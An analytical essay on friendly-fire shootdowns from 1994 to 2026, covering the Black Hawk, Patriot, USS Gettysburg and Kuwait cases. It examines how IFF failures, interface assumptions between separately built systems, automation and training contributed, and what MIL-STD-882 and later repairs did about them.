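| F/A-18, 2003 | Tactical director | Batteries that ready their launchers will wait for an order to fire | In automatic mode, a ready launcher could fire without one |

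The last row depends on Hawley's account of the order, which Central Command's version does not confirm.

The comparison gets harder as the number of systems grows. *n* systems form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five systems form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that Patriot's "kill chain", meaning everything that affects the decision to fire, expanded over 25 years to include more components inside and outside the unit. Each added component could pass its own tests and still be built on false assumptions about the others.

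### Faults inside one system

Leveson and colleagues provide the best support for the claim that each system worked as specified. They concluded that in 1994 all the physical components worked exactly as intended, except perhaps the IFF. They list the radio frequencies, the anti-jamming feature and the Mode 1 codes as bad interactions between equipment that was working correctly.

That explanation accounts for the equipment but not for the AWACS crew, who had friendly IFF replies on their displays for about five minutes and did nothing about them. They could have spoken up without any change to a neighboring system.

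Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles are a harder case because, as far as anyone has shown, the software applied them correctly, but they were far too broad for Iraq. *Machine Failing* distinguishes two senses of software failure. In the narrow sense, software fails when it does not meet its written requirements. The broad sense also includes software that meets them but does not serve the people who have to use it. Patriot's criteria failed in the broad sense, even though they may have met the written requirements.

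The opening premise of the argument against separate assurance can be true only in the narrow sense that each system complied with its specification. In that sense it establishes little, because a system can comply perfectly with a bad specification. A better review of Patriot alone could have rejected its criteria as unsuited to the weapons Iraq had, without any knowledge of a Tornado's power supply.

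The Tornado also had a fault, and a thorough review of the aircraft alone might have found that its IFF could lose power without a warning in the cockpit.

Whether separate assurance was to blame for the loss of the F/A-18 depends largely on where the false missile track came from. *Machine Failing* attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If so, each radar could have passed every test alone and produced false tracks only when near another, and the failure would lie almost entirely at the interface between them. But the article states this more definitely than the public evidence warrants, and the track may have had another source.

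An alert AWACS crew would probably have saved the Black Hawks, and narrower missile criteria would probably have saved the Tornado. Better assurance of individual systems could therefore have prevented at least two of the three shootdowns. The premise is still partly right, because most of the equipment did what its makers had specified and this was not enough to make it safe.

### Rules that had once fitted together

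The argument also treats the false assumptions as part of the original specifications. In his 2000 book on the Black Hawk shootdown, Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organizations, instead attributed the accident to "practical drift", his term for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure.

In drift, planners first write consistent rules for a whole operation. Units then adapt the rules they find awkward for daily work. Each change makes sense locally and causes no trouble while the units seldom depend closely on one another. When they eventually do, each unit expects the others to be following the original rules. On this account, a review at the start of the operation could have compared every rule with every other and found no problem.

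Parts of the 1994 record fit this well, especially the AWACS crews' habit of skipping the handover for helicopters. Leveson and colleagues describe this as a gradual move toward more efficient practices. The operation went more than three years without an accident, and they believe local workarounds hid its problems from senior commanders during that time.

But they also found that nobody had established a procedure for AWACS crews to handle helicopters in the zone. If that is right, the crews had drifted from a general rule that planners had written with fixed-wing aircraft in mind. The list of aircraft for which F-15 pilots had to switch off their anti-jamming feature is a clearer exception to Snook's theory, because it omitted the Black Hawk.

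Other mismatches came from official decisions. When the operation's mission changed in September 1991, its leaders abolished the post that linked the Army and Air Force staffs but did not revise the operations plan. Leveson and colleagues call this "asynchronous evolution", in which somebody changes one part of an arrangement but not a related part. They explain the radio mismatch the same way, since the Air Force had modernized its radios and the Army had not.

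These explanations call for different remedies. Commanders can look for drift by regularly comparing what units do with what the rules require. That comparison would not reveal asynchronous evolution, because everyone may be following the rules exactly. To catch it, whoever changes a rule or a radio has to ask which other units relied on the old one.

Drift cannot explain the order that preceded the F/A-18 shootdown, because the procedure of keeping launchers on standby was at most ten days old. Patriot as a whole did change slowly, but it was the equipment that moved away from the practice, the opposite of Snook's pattern. Hawley describes how upgrades over 25 years gradually turned crews from operators into supervisors of an automatic system, while the Army kept training and testing them much as before.

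The premise therefore needs to specify a date, because an assumption can be true when a reviewer checks it and false three years later. Even a complete check at the start would not have protected the helicopters in 1994.

### Inadequate control at every level

Leveson's model of accidents is the main challenge to the idea that the problem was at the boundaries between systems. It begins with a constraint, such as a ban on firing at friendly aircraft. People at each level of an organization must enforce it on the level below, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff down through the task force and the AWACS crew to the pilots.

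To do this, they need adequate procedures, an accurate idea of what is happening below them, feedback to keep that idea accurate, and some way of acting in time. They also have to coordinate with anyone else who controls the same thing. An analyst asks which of these was missing at each level. In this model, an accident is a failure to enforce a constraint, and a broken part is only one way that can happen.

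Leveson and colleagues found something missing at every level in the 1994 shootdown, and they list 12 flawed or missing actions by the operation's senior staff. By a rough count, five of these involve connections between organizations, including the failures to give the F-15 pilots the helicopter flight plans and to coordinate Army and Air Force equipment. The other seven mostly concern training, supervision and discipline, including poor simulator sessions for the AWACS crew and weak control over reckless flying by F-15 pilots. A review limited to the interfaces would have missed most of those seven.

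There were also commanders responsible for the whole. The commander of the air component had tactical control over every aircraft in the zone, including the Army helicopters, although his operational control extended only to Air Force planes. Above him, the task force commander had ultimate responsibility for coordinating the two. But neither man had an analysis that showed whether the two sets of procedures fitted together.

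Responsibilities further down overlapped in a way that left gaps. The AWACS surveillance crew told investigators that they were responsible for the area south of the 36th parallel, while the controllers dealt with everything north of it. The controllers thought the surveillance crew had to identify unknown aircraft anywhere. Air Force regulations agreed with the controllers, at least for unknown aircraft in the zone. Each group could have done its job as it understood it and still left an unknown aircraft to the other. (All of them were speaking under the threat of court-martial, so these accounts may be partly self-serving.)

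Leveson's model has a weakness similar to that of the interface argument. If an accident is by definition a failure to enforce a safety constraint, an analyst will find inadequate control behind every accident, so finding it "at every level" is less significant than it sounds. The particular gaps still show that an interface review would have been only part of the remedy.

The Army's assurance of Patriot shows that such gaps can also exist within a single program. MANPRINT, the Army's program for checking that soldiers can operate its equipment, divides the work among fields such as human factors engineering, personnel, training and system safety. Hawley reviewed about 20 years of its Patriot assessments and found that questions between these fields "simply fell through the cracks". Specialists in controls and displays could judge a console acceptable, and training specialists could assess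 the course, without anyone asking whether graduates of the course could supervise Patriot's automation.

This supports the premise about missing analysis, but it also casts doubt on whether putting one organization in charge would solve the problem. These specialists all worked on one weapon for one service. The Army had recognized in its regulations that someone needed to integrate their findings, but according to Hawley it set up no mechanism for doing so.

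### Hawley's case against the automation

Hawley himself blames the 2003 shootdowns mainly on a failure to prepare people for automation. He traces them to a design approach he calls "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate whatever they can and leave people to handle the rest. He says Patriot's developers paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could perform them, or how to train them.

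Hawley argues that the Army adopted the automatic mode of Safeguard, the defense against nuclear missiles, for Patriot without fully considering how different Patriot's operating conditions would be. In a nuclear war, commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes in exchange for speed. After the 1991 war, the Army made matters worse by assigning less experienced crews to Patriot and giving them less training.

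The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the misclassified tracks that tests had revealed, but Hawley found that nobody had checked whether they could. An Army board of inquiry later concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's organization how to keep crews alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley argues that people are very bad at this, and that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

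A comparison with the Navy gives his case some support. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the capabilities of the Navy's Aegis system as very similar to Patriot's. But an Aegis crew can switch on automatic rules individually or together. One sends IFF queries within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes tracks that look like clutter. Automatic firing is a further option with its own conditions. Patriot offered fewer such choices, and Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default.

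The comparison has limits, because finer control over the automation did not stop the Aegis cruiser Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. CSET also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. If the Tornado was shot down this way, the crew's trust in a symbol on the screen would still explain the decision to fire, but Patriot's inheritance from Safeguard would matter less.

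It is uncertain how much difference better training would have made. An expert crew might have doubted the missile symbol for the Tornado, but they would have had little other information and about a minute to decide (less than ten seconds, according to Hawley's 2007 review). Expertise probably mattered more in the F/A-18 case, because a tactical director who thoroughly understood the automatic mode would have known what his order would do.

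Hawley's explanation does not fit the 1994 shootdown at all, because the lead F-15 pilot wrongly distrusted a machine that had briefly given him correct information.

Hawley's account is also less of a rival than it first appears. In Armed Forces Journal, he wrote that Patriot's problems came more from the lack of a properly functioning "work system," which he said included outside command posts, than from individual equipment. He wanted the Army to analyze and test the crewed weapon within its organization, because testing the hardware alone gives a misleading picture. The belief that crews would compensate for misclassified tracks is itself an interface assumption, and probably the most damaging one in the Patriot cases. Hawley adds that nobody corrected it because the people on both sides found it comfortable.

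### Whether better checks could have prevented such accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow would expect accidents like these even in very careful organizations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that they are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways that operators cannot foresee, and tight coupling leaves so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Managing complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgment, but tight coupling requires central control, and Perrow thought no organization could fully provide both.

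If he is right, checking assumptions together would reduce accidents but not eliminate them. A claim that some accident will happen sooner or later is hard to test, but one can check whether these shootdowns have the features he describes. The Black Hawk shootdown mostly does not, because the F-15 pilots had time to make another pass or even to go back and refuel. The Tornado's crew and the battery had very little time, but Patriot's misclassification of aircraft was a known problem, not an unforeseeable combination of small faults.

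The F/A-18 shootdown fits this explanation best, because a false track, an automatic mode and a ten-day-old procedure together turned an order to prepare into a launch. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, agrees in *Machine Failing* that the false tracks would have been hard to discover during development. By April 2003, however, Patriot crews had been seeing them for weeks, even if the designers had not foreseen them.

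Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but he also lists many things the Army could have done differently. The two positions are compatible if such accidents are unavoidable only in the sense that the risk can never fall to zero. That is true of almost any weapon, and it gives no reason to tolerate a particular fault.

Ding's own explanation begins with how the US military buys software. The military has usually followed a fixed sequence, known as the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and users try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much. Ding argues that this produces confusing controls, hides problems that users would have noticed, and leaves known faults in place.

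He traces Patriot's troubles to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernize its software. Hawley told him that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Congressional auditors also found that in earlier rounds of development the Army had gone ahead with production after tests revealed major problems.

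Ding's most telling example comes from 1991, when Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without restarting it. They had made a false assumption about how another group would behave, and one conversation with a crew might have exposed it.

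Procurement therefore helps to explain why false assumptions survive, but it does not replace the interface explanation, which accounts for more of the failures. Ding does not discuss the Black Hawks, and no contractor wrote the helicopters' exemption or the Air Tasking Order, though the incompatible radios would fit his theory better. Closer contact between Raytheon and Patriot crews could have produced missile criteria that users could adjust for each war, but it would not have revealed that a British aircraft could lose its IFF without warning its crew.

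Ding's evidence also cannot fully separate bad procurement from complacency. The Army may have left the misclassification problem alone because the waterfall model made repairs expensive, or because it thought after 1991 that the system worked. His positive example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software team whose planning tool struggled under the load of the 2021 evacuation from Kabul. Its developers worked with users and made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and a planning tool is much easier to change safely than a weapon.

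### What the US military's safety standard requires

MIL-STD-882 is the US military's standard for finding hazards in a system and reducing the risk they pose. The current edition, E, includes three analyses of increasing scope. A subsystem hazard analysis covers one part of a system, such as a radar. A system hazard analysis covers the parts working together, such as a Patriot battery. A system-of-systems hazard analysis covers separately built systems that are used together, such as Patriot, AWACS and the aircraft around them.

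The table shows how their status changed. The numbers are those of the tasks in the current edition.

| Analysis | January 1993 (edition C) | February 2000 (edition D) | May 2012 (edition E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsystem (task 204) | Optional task | No task description | Optional task again |
| System (task 205) | Optional task | No task description | Optional task again |
| System of systems (task 209) | None | None | New optional task |

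The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) was the edition in force in 2003. As part of a wider reform, it dropped the detailed tasks so that the standard would set goals and leave the methods to contractors. Both government and industry asked for the tasks back, according to the foreword to the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which restored them and added the system-of-systems analysis. All three shootdowns therefore happened before the standard contained a task of that name. The systems had been designed even earlier, and manufacturers had to follow the edition in their contracts.

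Even now, none of the three analyses is automatically required. If a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory, so a program can comply without doing a system-of-systems analysis by that name. It is also unclear who would order one, since a contract normally covers one program, and no single program office was responsible for both an American missile battery and a British aircraft.

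An analysis of this kind would have found some of the broken assumptions more easily than others:

- **The missing IFF reply.** An ordinary system hazard analysis of Patriot could have found this by asking what the computer would do with a friendly aircraft that was silent and descending. A wider analysis might have added that published return routes could bring many such aircraft toward a battery.
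- **The incompatible radios.** A system-of-systems analysis should have found these almost immediately, because the Air Force knew which aircraft had the new sets.
- **The false missile tracks.** If they came from radars interfering with one another, an analysis of several batteries operating close together could have identified the hazard. It might still have taken a field test to show how often it happened.
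- **The order to ready the launchers.** An analyst who listed each combination of operating mode and launcher state would have seen the danger, but the standby procedure was so new that the analyst would have had to do this during the war.
- **The helicopters' exemption.** An analysis written for an equipment contract would almost certainly have missed this, because it was a local rule that the operation's own staff had made.

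The standard formally covers systems in use as well as their design, but its methods suit hazards that engineers can find before the equipment reaches the field. Several of the worst assumptions arose later, in orders and workarounds. To catch them, someone in the theater would have had to repeat the analysis each time the orders changed.

Edition E is still in force with small amendments. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a version dated 27 September 2023 as the latest, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to edition E in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026. DeLuca and Vega (2024), two Pentagon officials, reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. A joint working group was considering whether to revise it, cancel it in favor of a civilian standard, or replace some of its material. If the standard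 was revised, the Air Force would prepare an edition F in stages.

### Warnings before the shootdowns

The false assumption is easy to find after an accident, but a reviewer in 1993 or 2002 would have faced hundreds of assumptions, most of them true, with nothing to indicate which would matter. Answering this objection requires evidence of warnings given before the accident, preferably in documents from the time.

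Hawley's own warning is the best known. His 1992 paper "The Human Side of Automation" applied research on people and automation to air defense, and he urged Army developers, without success, to be cautious with Patriot's automatic mode. After the 2003 shootdowns, he gave the paper to the officer in charge of the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had "predicted everything that happened".

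That is too generous. Hawley told the story himself many years later, and he and two colleagues did not publish a version of the paper until 2005. The paper was about how people behave around automation, so it is unlikely to have predicted missing Mode 1 codes or a silent Tornado. Elsewhere, Hawley claims only that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of error that will occur, but not when or how often. On that reading, the paper was a good warning about crews who trust a machine too much.

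The evidence about IFF is stronger, because it was known before the war that a friendly aircraft might fail to reply. Although the Defense Science Board reported Mode 4's poor results in exercises only after the war, it had recorded doubts about IFF in 1996, and the military's backup procedures dated from December 2002.

There were also warnings about particular mistakes, such as the helicopter pilots' complaints about radar locks and radios in October 1993 and the friendly aircraft that Patriot units targeted in the March 2000 exercise. This evidence shows that several of the dangers were on a fairly short list of known problems. It doesn't prove that a reviewer would have singled them out, because nobody has counted how many warnings about the same systems were not followed by an accident.

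But this reply to the hindsight objection also weakens the case against separate assurance. If people already knew about the unreliable IFF, the misclassified tracks and the helicopters' radios, they would have learned little new from a joint analysis. The case also assumes that someone would have acted on the findings, which the record gives little reason to believe. A joint analysis might have shown how the known problems could combine, for instance that an unreliable transponder was far more dangerous near a computer that treated an aircraft's failure to reply as evidence that it was hostile. That could have made repairs more urgent, but someone with authority would still have had to order them.

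When the Army later tested new Patriot software, Hawley found that the commands in charge of training did not have to respond to training faults revealed by the test. The Army's independent evaluator could only inform them. For equipment faults, the program manager had to produce a plan for correcting them, and the evaluator monitored progress. Many of the false assumptions in 2003 concerned what crews knew and how they would behave, so even if a perfect analysis had identified them, the training commands could have ignored many of the findings.

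## Repairs after the shootdowns, and later cases

After the shootdowns of 1994 and 2003, the armed forces addressed several of the investigators' criticisms by replacing the encrypted IFF mode, updating Patriot's software and restricting when it could fire. But in December 2024, after weeks of trouble with its IFF and data link, a US Navy cruiser shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier.

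The Mode 1 codes, tasking order and radio frequencies used in 1994 were specific to Operation Provide Comfort, so correcting them would not have fixed those used in the next operation. Nine years later, the battery that shot down the Tornado went to war with no Mode 1 codes. GAO's account of the aftermath of the 1994 shootdown deals mainly with discipline, which removed some people from their posts but left their successors with the same equipment.

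In 1996 the Defense Science Board asked for a thorough evaluation of Mark XII, which could have helped later operations too. But Mode 4 still performed very poorly in 2003, so any evaluation that followed did not lead to an adequate repair.

### Signals: Mode 5 and new Patriot software

Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, ties each exchange to the time of day, so an enemy cannot record a valid reply and replay it later. A reply can also include a number unique to the aircraft and, in a fuller version, its position. This information helps an operator match the reply to the right track when several aircraft are close together.

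These improvements mainly make a reply more trustworthy. They help much less when a friendly aircraft appears not to reply. A Mode 5 transponder without power sends nothing, and the crew on the ground still have to decide whether the aircraft is hostile.

The Army gave Patriot better Mode 5 equipment in Post-Deployment Build-8, a hardware and software package also meant to reduce false tracks. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reported for fiscal year 2016 that in ground tests, mostly with simulated targets, Patriot sometimes failed to detect or classify targets correctly or to transmit messages properly. Its IFF sent too many queries and seemed to work less well than in the previous build. The Army changed the software again and planned to check the correction in further tests running until August 2017.

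Patriot did better in that year's flight tests, intercepting five short-range ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and an aircraft. But these tests show only whether Patriot can hit a target, as it did in both of its 2003 shootdowns. Testing whether it would avoid firing on a friendly aircraft requires many friendly aircraft in the sky and a crew who don't know what to expect. The test office had recommended joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, as well as flight tests with unannounced launches, but both recommendations were still open.

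The Army also postponed a flight test against an anti-radiation missile until 2021 because it had no suitable target. Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for this type of weapon. Without the test, the Army had to rely more on models of how Patriot would handle a real anti-radiation missile.

The Army made some progress in connecting Patriot to other sensors. In November 2015 a Patriot interceptor destroyed a cruise missile using data sent from a separate Sentinel radar through the Army's new air defense command system. In another test, a problem starting the Link 16 network kept testers from demonstrating that the new build could work with it, although they did so in other tests. These results are ten years old, and the Army may have corrected the faults since then, but they show that it was still working on identification, classification and false tracks 13 years after the shootdowns.

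### Warnings: the British recommendations

The British inquiry into the Tornado made 12 recommendations, and the Ministry of Defence published five of them. One called for more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The two most specific repairs came from the Commander-in-Chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry's work and added recommendations of his own:

- Every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, with a question and a positive reply.
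- Engineers should modify the Tornado's IFF so that every type of failure sets off a warning in the cockpit.

The check after take-off corrects the weakness in the Rapier unit's log, because controllers can no longer take the absence of a complaint as a sign that the IFF works. The check would probably have exposed the fault in ZG710 if the equipment had already failed by then, but it could not detect a failure an hour later over Iraq. The cockpit warning covers that case, although its circuit can also fail.

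Neither repair alone would have protected the Tornado. A crew who learn that their IFF has failed still need clear instructions for getting home safely. They might have to call a controller, who would then have to warn every missile unit along the route. The battery that fired on ZG710 was so isolated that the warning might not have reached it.

The British inquiry mostly criticized Patriot, an American system, but none of its published recommendations would directly change how Patriot works. The inquiry instead asked that the American investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up on what the United States did. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said the recommendations were "currently being implemented". That statement does not establish whether or when engineers finished modifying the aircraft.

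### Authority: who may fire without asking

The Air Force made the bluntest repair after the shootdowns when it took away Patriot's authority to fire without permission. A battery that needs permission can still misclassify an aircraft, but someone with a wider view has a chance to stop the engagement. Unlike putting the launchers on standby, this safeguard does not depend on the operator remembering that switching them to "ready" can cause them to fire.

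The exchange with headquarters takes time, and it must finish before the last useful moment to launch an interceptor. A ballistic missile traveling at three times the speed of sound covers about six miles in ten seconds.

The earlier example with independent errors gives a way to compare the cost with the benefit. After an alarm, the odds were 2.5 to 1 in favor of a missile, so about 29 percent of alarms were friendly aircraft. Suppose that headquarters recognizes nine in ten of these, and that each shootdown would kill two people. Asking then saves about 0.51 lives per alarm. If every missile that gets through kills 28 people, as the Scud at Dhahran did in 1991, and *d* is the share of missiles that get through because of the delay, asking costs

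0.71 × *d* × 28 lives per alarm.

The two are equal when *d* is about 2.6 percent. If the delay lets through a larger share of missiles, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents. Most missiles would kill fewer people than the one at Dhahran, which strengthens the case for asking permission, but the calculation also assumes that headquarters can be reached and knows where its own aircraft are. When the link is down, the battery loses time and learns nothing. A rule about permission therefore also has to cover what a crew should do when nobody answers. If they may then fire in self-defense, they are in the same position as the crew who shot down the Tornado.

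More human control helps only if the person who decides has better information than the system that raised the alarm. In the F/A-18 case, the control center agreed with the batteries, so if they had explicitly asked for permission, they might still have launched a few seconds later.

### Training

The Pentagon's test office found in 2013 that Patriot training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. It had reached the same conclusion in tests of the two previous software builds, and its recommendation to improve training was still open in 2016. This fits Hawley's finding that the commands responsible for training did not have to correct faults found in testing. Training may have improved and still fallen short, because each new build also gave crews more to learn.

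The training software for the new build sometimes produced spurious alerts and displayed some of its scripted targets incorrectly. An accidental false alert is poor practice for recognizing real ones, because neither the student nor the instructor may know it is false. The test office also asked the Army to use test units with a realistic range of skill, because results from an unusually good crew would hide the problems an ordinary crew would have.

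### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for air defense in the carrier Harry S. Truman's group, which was in the Red Sea fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. On the night of 21 December 2024 GMT (22 December local time), the cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew of two ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

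The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. Air Force Times gives the fullest timeline, while TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes more of the findings about equipment.

The cruiser had operated with the ships it was protecting on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It rejoined them in the Red Sea on 18 December. An official in the group told investigators that he would have liked more than two days of joint sailing practice, so that the crews could find out what did not work and try something else. Instead, they had gone from one exercise to the next on a list.

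On 21 December the carrier launched its aircraft at about 5 p.m. to attack targets in Yemen. The cruiser's crew had not taken part in planning the mission. The air and missile defense commander had not fully approved the air wing's plan for defending the ships, and not every unit had received it. Link 16 failed at about 6 p.m. and stayed down until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy had expected, so commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. This change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise his concern.

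As the jets returned, people aboard the cruiser thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed. According to The Washington Times (2025), the shift had also changed in the ship's combat information center, where the crew track and identify aircraft. The new operators did not know that the IFF was faulty. The F/A-18s appeared on their screens as unknown, and the team "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles" (quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025).

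The crew had several other ways to learn what the tracks were, but most of them were in poor condition.

| Source of information | What it could have shown | Its condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A friendly reply from each jet | Intermittent faults for weeks; the operators on duty did not know it was not working |
| Link 16 | The jets' own reports of their position and identity | Down for about three hours; back for more than two hours before the shots, but investigators still listed a fault in these reports |
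| The cruiser's main radar | Where the tracks had come from | Coverage reduced for a helicopter landing until shortly before the shots |
| A radar aircraft overhead | A separate view of the tracks | Trouble with its radar |
| Flight plans and radio calls | Which jets were still due back | An incomplete plan, and some calls that nobody acknowledged |

Link 16 had returned by 11:25 p.m., when the cruiser fired, so the three-hour outage cannot by itself explain the shootdown. The investigators wrote that the link's performance had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks and that the link had failed repeatedly. Even when it was running, it may not have delivered the jets' position reports properly.

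The IFF equipment sometimes failed to show Mode 5 replies, showed old information, or did not match a reply to its track in the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. The matching fault is an interface failure in the strict sense, since a jet could reply correctly and the network could track it correctly without the operator seeing that the reply and the track belonged together. TWZ quotes a Navy officer who said that the underlying software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but had affected ships across the fleet.

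The aircrew could see the mistake before anyone on the ships corrected it. They watched the first missile rise and at first took it for a shot at a drone, until it turned toward them. The crew of the second jet, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another missile coming. They accelerated, and the pilot kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before hitting the water. (The Washington Times instead says that the missile deactivated before impact.)

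At 11:25 p.m. the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes the battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold or cease fire, and the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to stop. An order within the first minute might have prevented the second launch. The rest of the delay caused no further damage, but another jet was still within the cruiser's range.

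### A link believed to be working

The investigators attributed part of the mistake to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Unlike the Tornado's crew in 2003, several members of the Gettysburg's crew knew that their IFF often failed, but they had not properly reported the problem up the chain of command. The people on duty did not know that it was failing at the time.

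Knowing that a link is unreliable is not enough for an operator who has to interpret silence. The operator needs to know whether it is working now. Let *q* be the chance that a ship's IFF is down and shows no replies at all, and suppose that working IFF misses 2 percent of friendly aircraft. The share of friends that appear silent is then

*m* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.02.

Putting this into the earlier formula for P(friend | silence) gives the following results if friendly aircraft and missiles are equally common. The figures are again invented.

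| Chance that the ship's IFF is down | Chance that a silent track is friendly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 100% | 50% |

When a track does not reply to an IFF query, the screen may look the same whether the IFF is working or down. An operator who is sure that it works will treat the silence as almost conclusive evidence that the track is not friendly. If the IFF is certainly down, the silence carries no information, and the operator should judge the track as if nobody had sent a query.

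Telling the operators about the IFF fault would probably have helped, but it might not have saved the jet. They also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so, like the F-15 pilots in 1994, they had no reason to expect one, whether or not the IFF was working. On the Gettysburg, this belief and the belief that the IFF worked reinforced each other, because a returning jet with no visible IFF reply would not have contradicted either.

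The display can make the problem worse in opposite ways. On the AWACS display in 1994, an uncertain position looked like empty sky. Some of the cruiser's faults left "stale IFF video", presumably old replies that stayed on the screen. Showing the time of the last valid reply beside each track would help with both, since operators could see that an aircraft had recently been there or that the information was old.

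It would also help to distinguish "no reply" from "equipment not working", as the Stinger missile's interrogator does. A ship's crew can check their equipment by querying aircraft known to be friendly. If working IFF misses 2 percent of friends, and each miss is independent, two known friends in a row will both appear silent only once in 2,500 tries, so a crew who get that result should suspect their equipment. They would have to repeat the check often, because an intermittent fault can come back a minute later.

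Despite the equipment problems, the investigators concluded that the information available to the captain, taken together, did not support firing. They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover it. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. In January 2025 another officer replaced Hodges. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times reports that he left after a normal two-year tour. The Navy has not published the disciplinary results.

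The public summary covers less than the investigation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" from the cruiser's crew, and a lack of cohesion across the group, but does not mention the IFF or Link 16. The American summary of the Tornado case similarly left out Patriot's classification criteria. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed the investigation, went further and wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and limited practice.

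The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, and started 15 training initiatives. It also set up an office to carry lessons from accidents into future training. The repairs address both the software and the crews, but the amount spent does not show whether they work. A senior Navy official told reporters that he could not say "with full confidence" that the service had addressed everything that might happen.

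### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, local time, the US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait during the American war against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), released the same day, said that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down the fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

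The term "air defenses" can include fighters as well as ground-based missiles. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites unnamed sources who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, whose account Ryan relays in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones were reportedly entering Kuwait's airspace. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind, which fits this account but does not confirm it.

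*Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that in June Iranian state television presented three men as Iranian pilots. They said they had bombed an American base in Kuwait from very low altitude, and that the confusion had led a Kuwaiti jet to shoot down the F-15s. Iran had an obvious interest in claiming credit. Binnie also noted that nobody had corroborated the report of a single F/A-18.

Some later coverage dropped this uncertainty. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three. But the latest version of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, cites only Central Command's statement about friendly fire and gives no cause. The service works from public sources, so its report does not rule out a classified finding.

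It isn't known whether the F-15Es' IFF was on, whether the Kuwaiti forces sent a query, or what they were told about American flights. After the shootdown, Kuwait mentioned "joint technical measures" without explaining them. These may have corrected a mismatch between the two countries' systems or been a precaution during the investigation. A pilot who ignored a clear friendly reply would have made a different kind of mistake from one who never received it. Until investigators publish information about the signals, there is no good basis for calling the shootdown an interface failure.

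### How far the repairs reduced the risk

The later cases do not show that the Patriot repairs failed. The Gettysburg was a Navy ship with a different combat system, and there is no public evidence that a Patriot battery shot down the F-15Es. The Gettysburg case does suggest that a better identification signal and a human decision are not enough to prevent fratricide. The ship's IFF was supposed to handle Mode 5, and its captain decided to fire, but neither protected the jet when a display was faulty and the crew was wrong about which aircraft were still flying.

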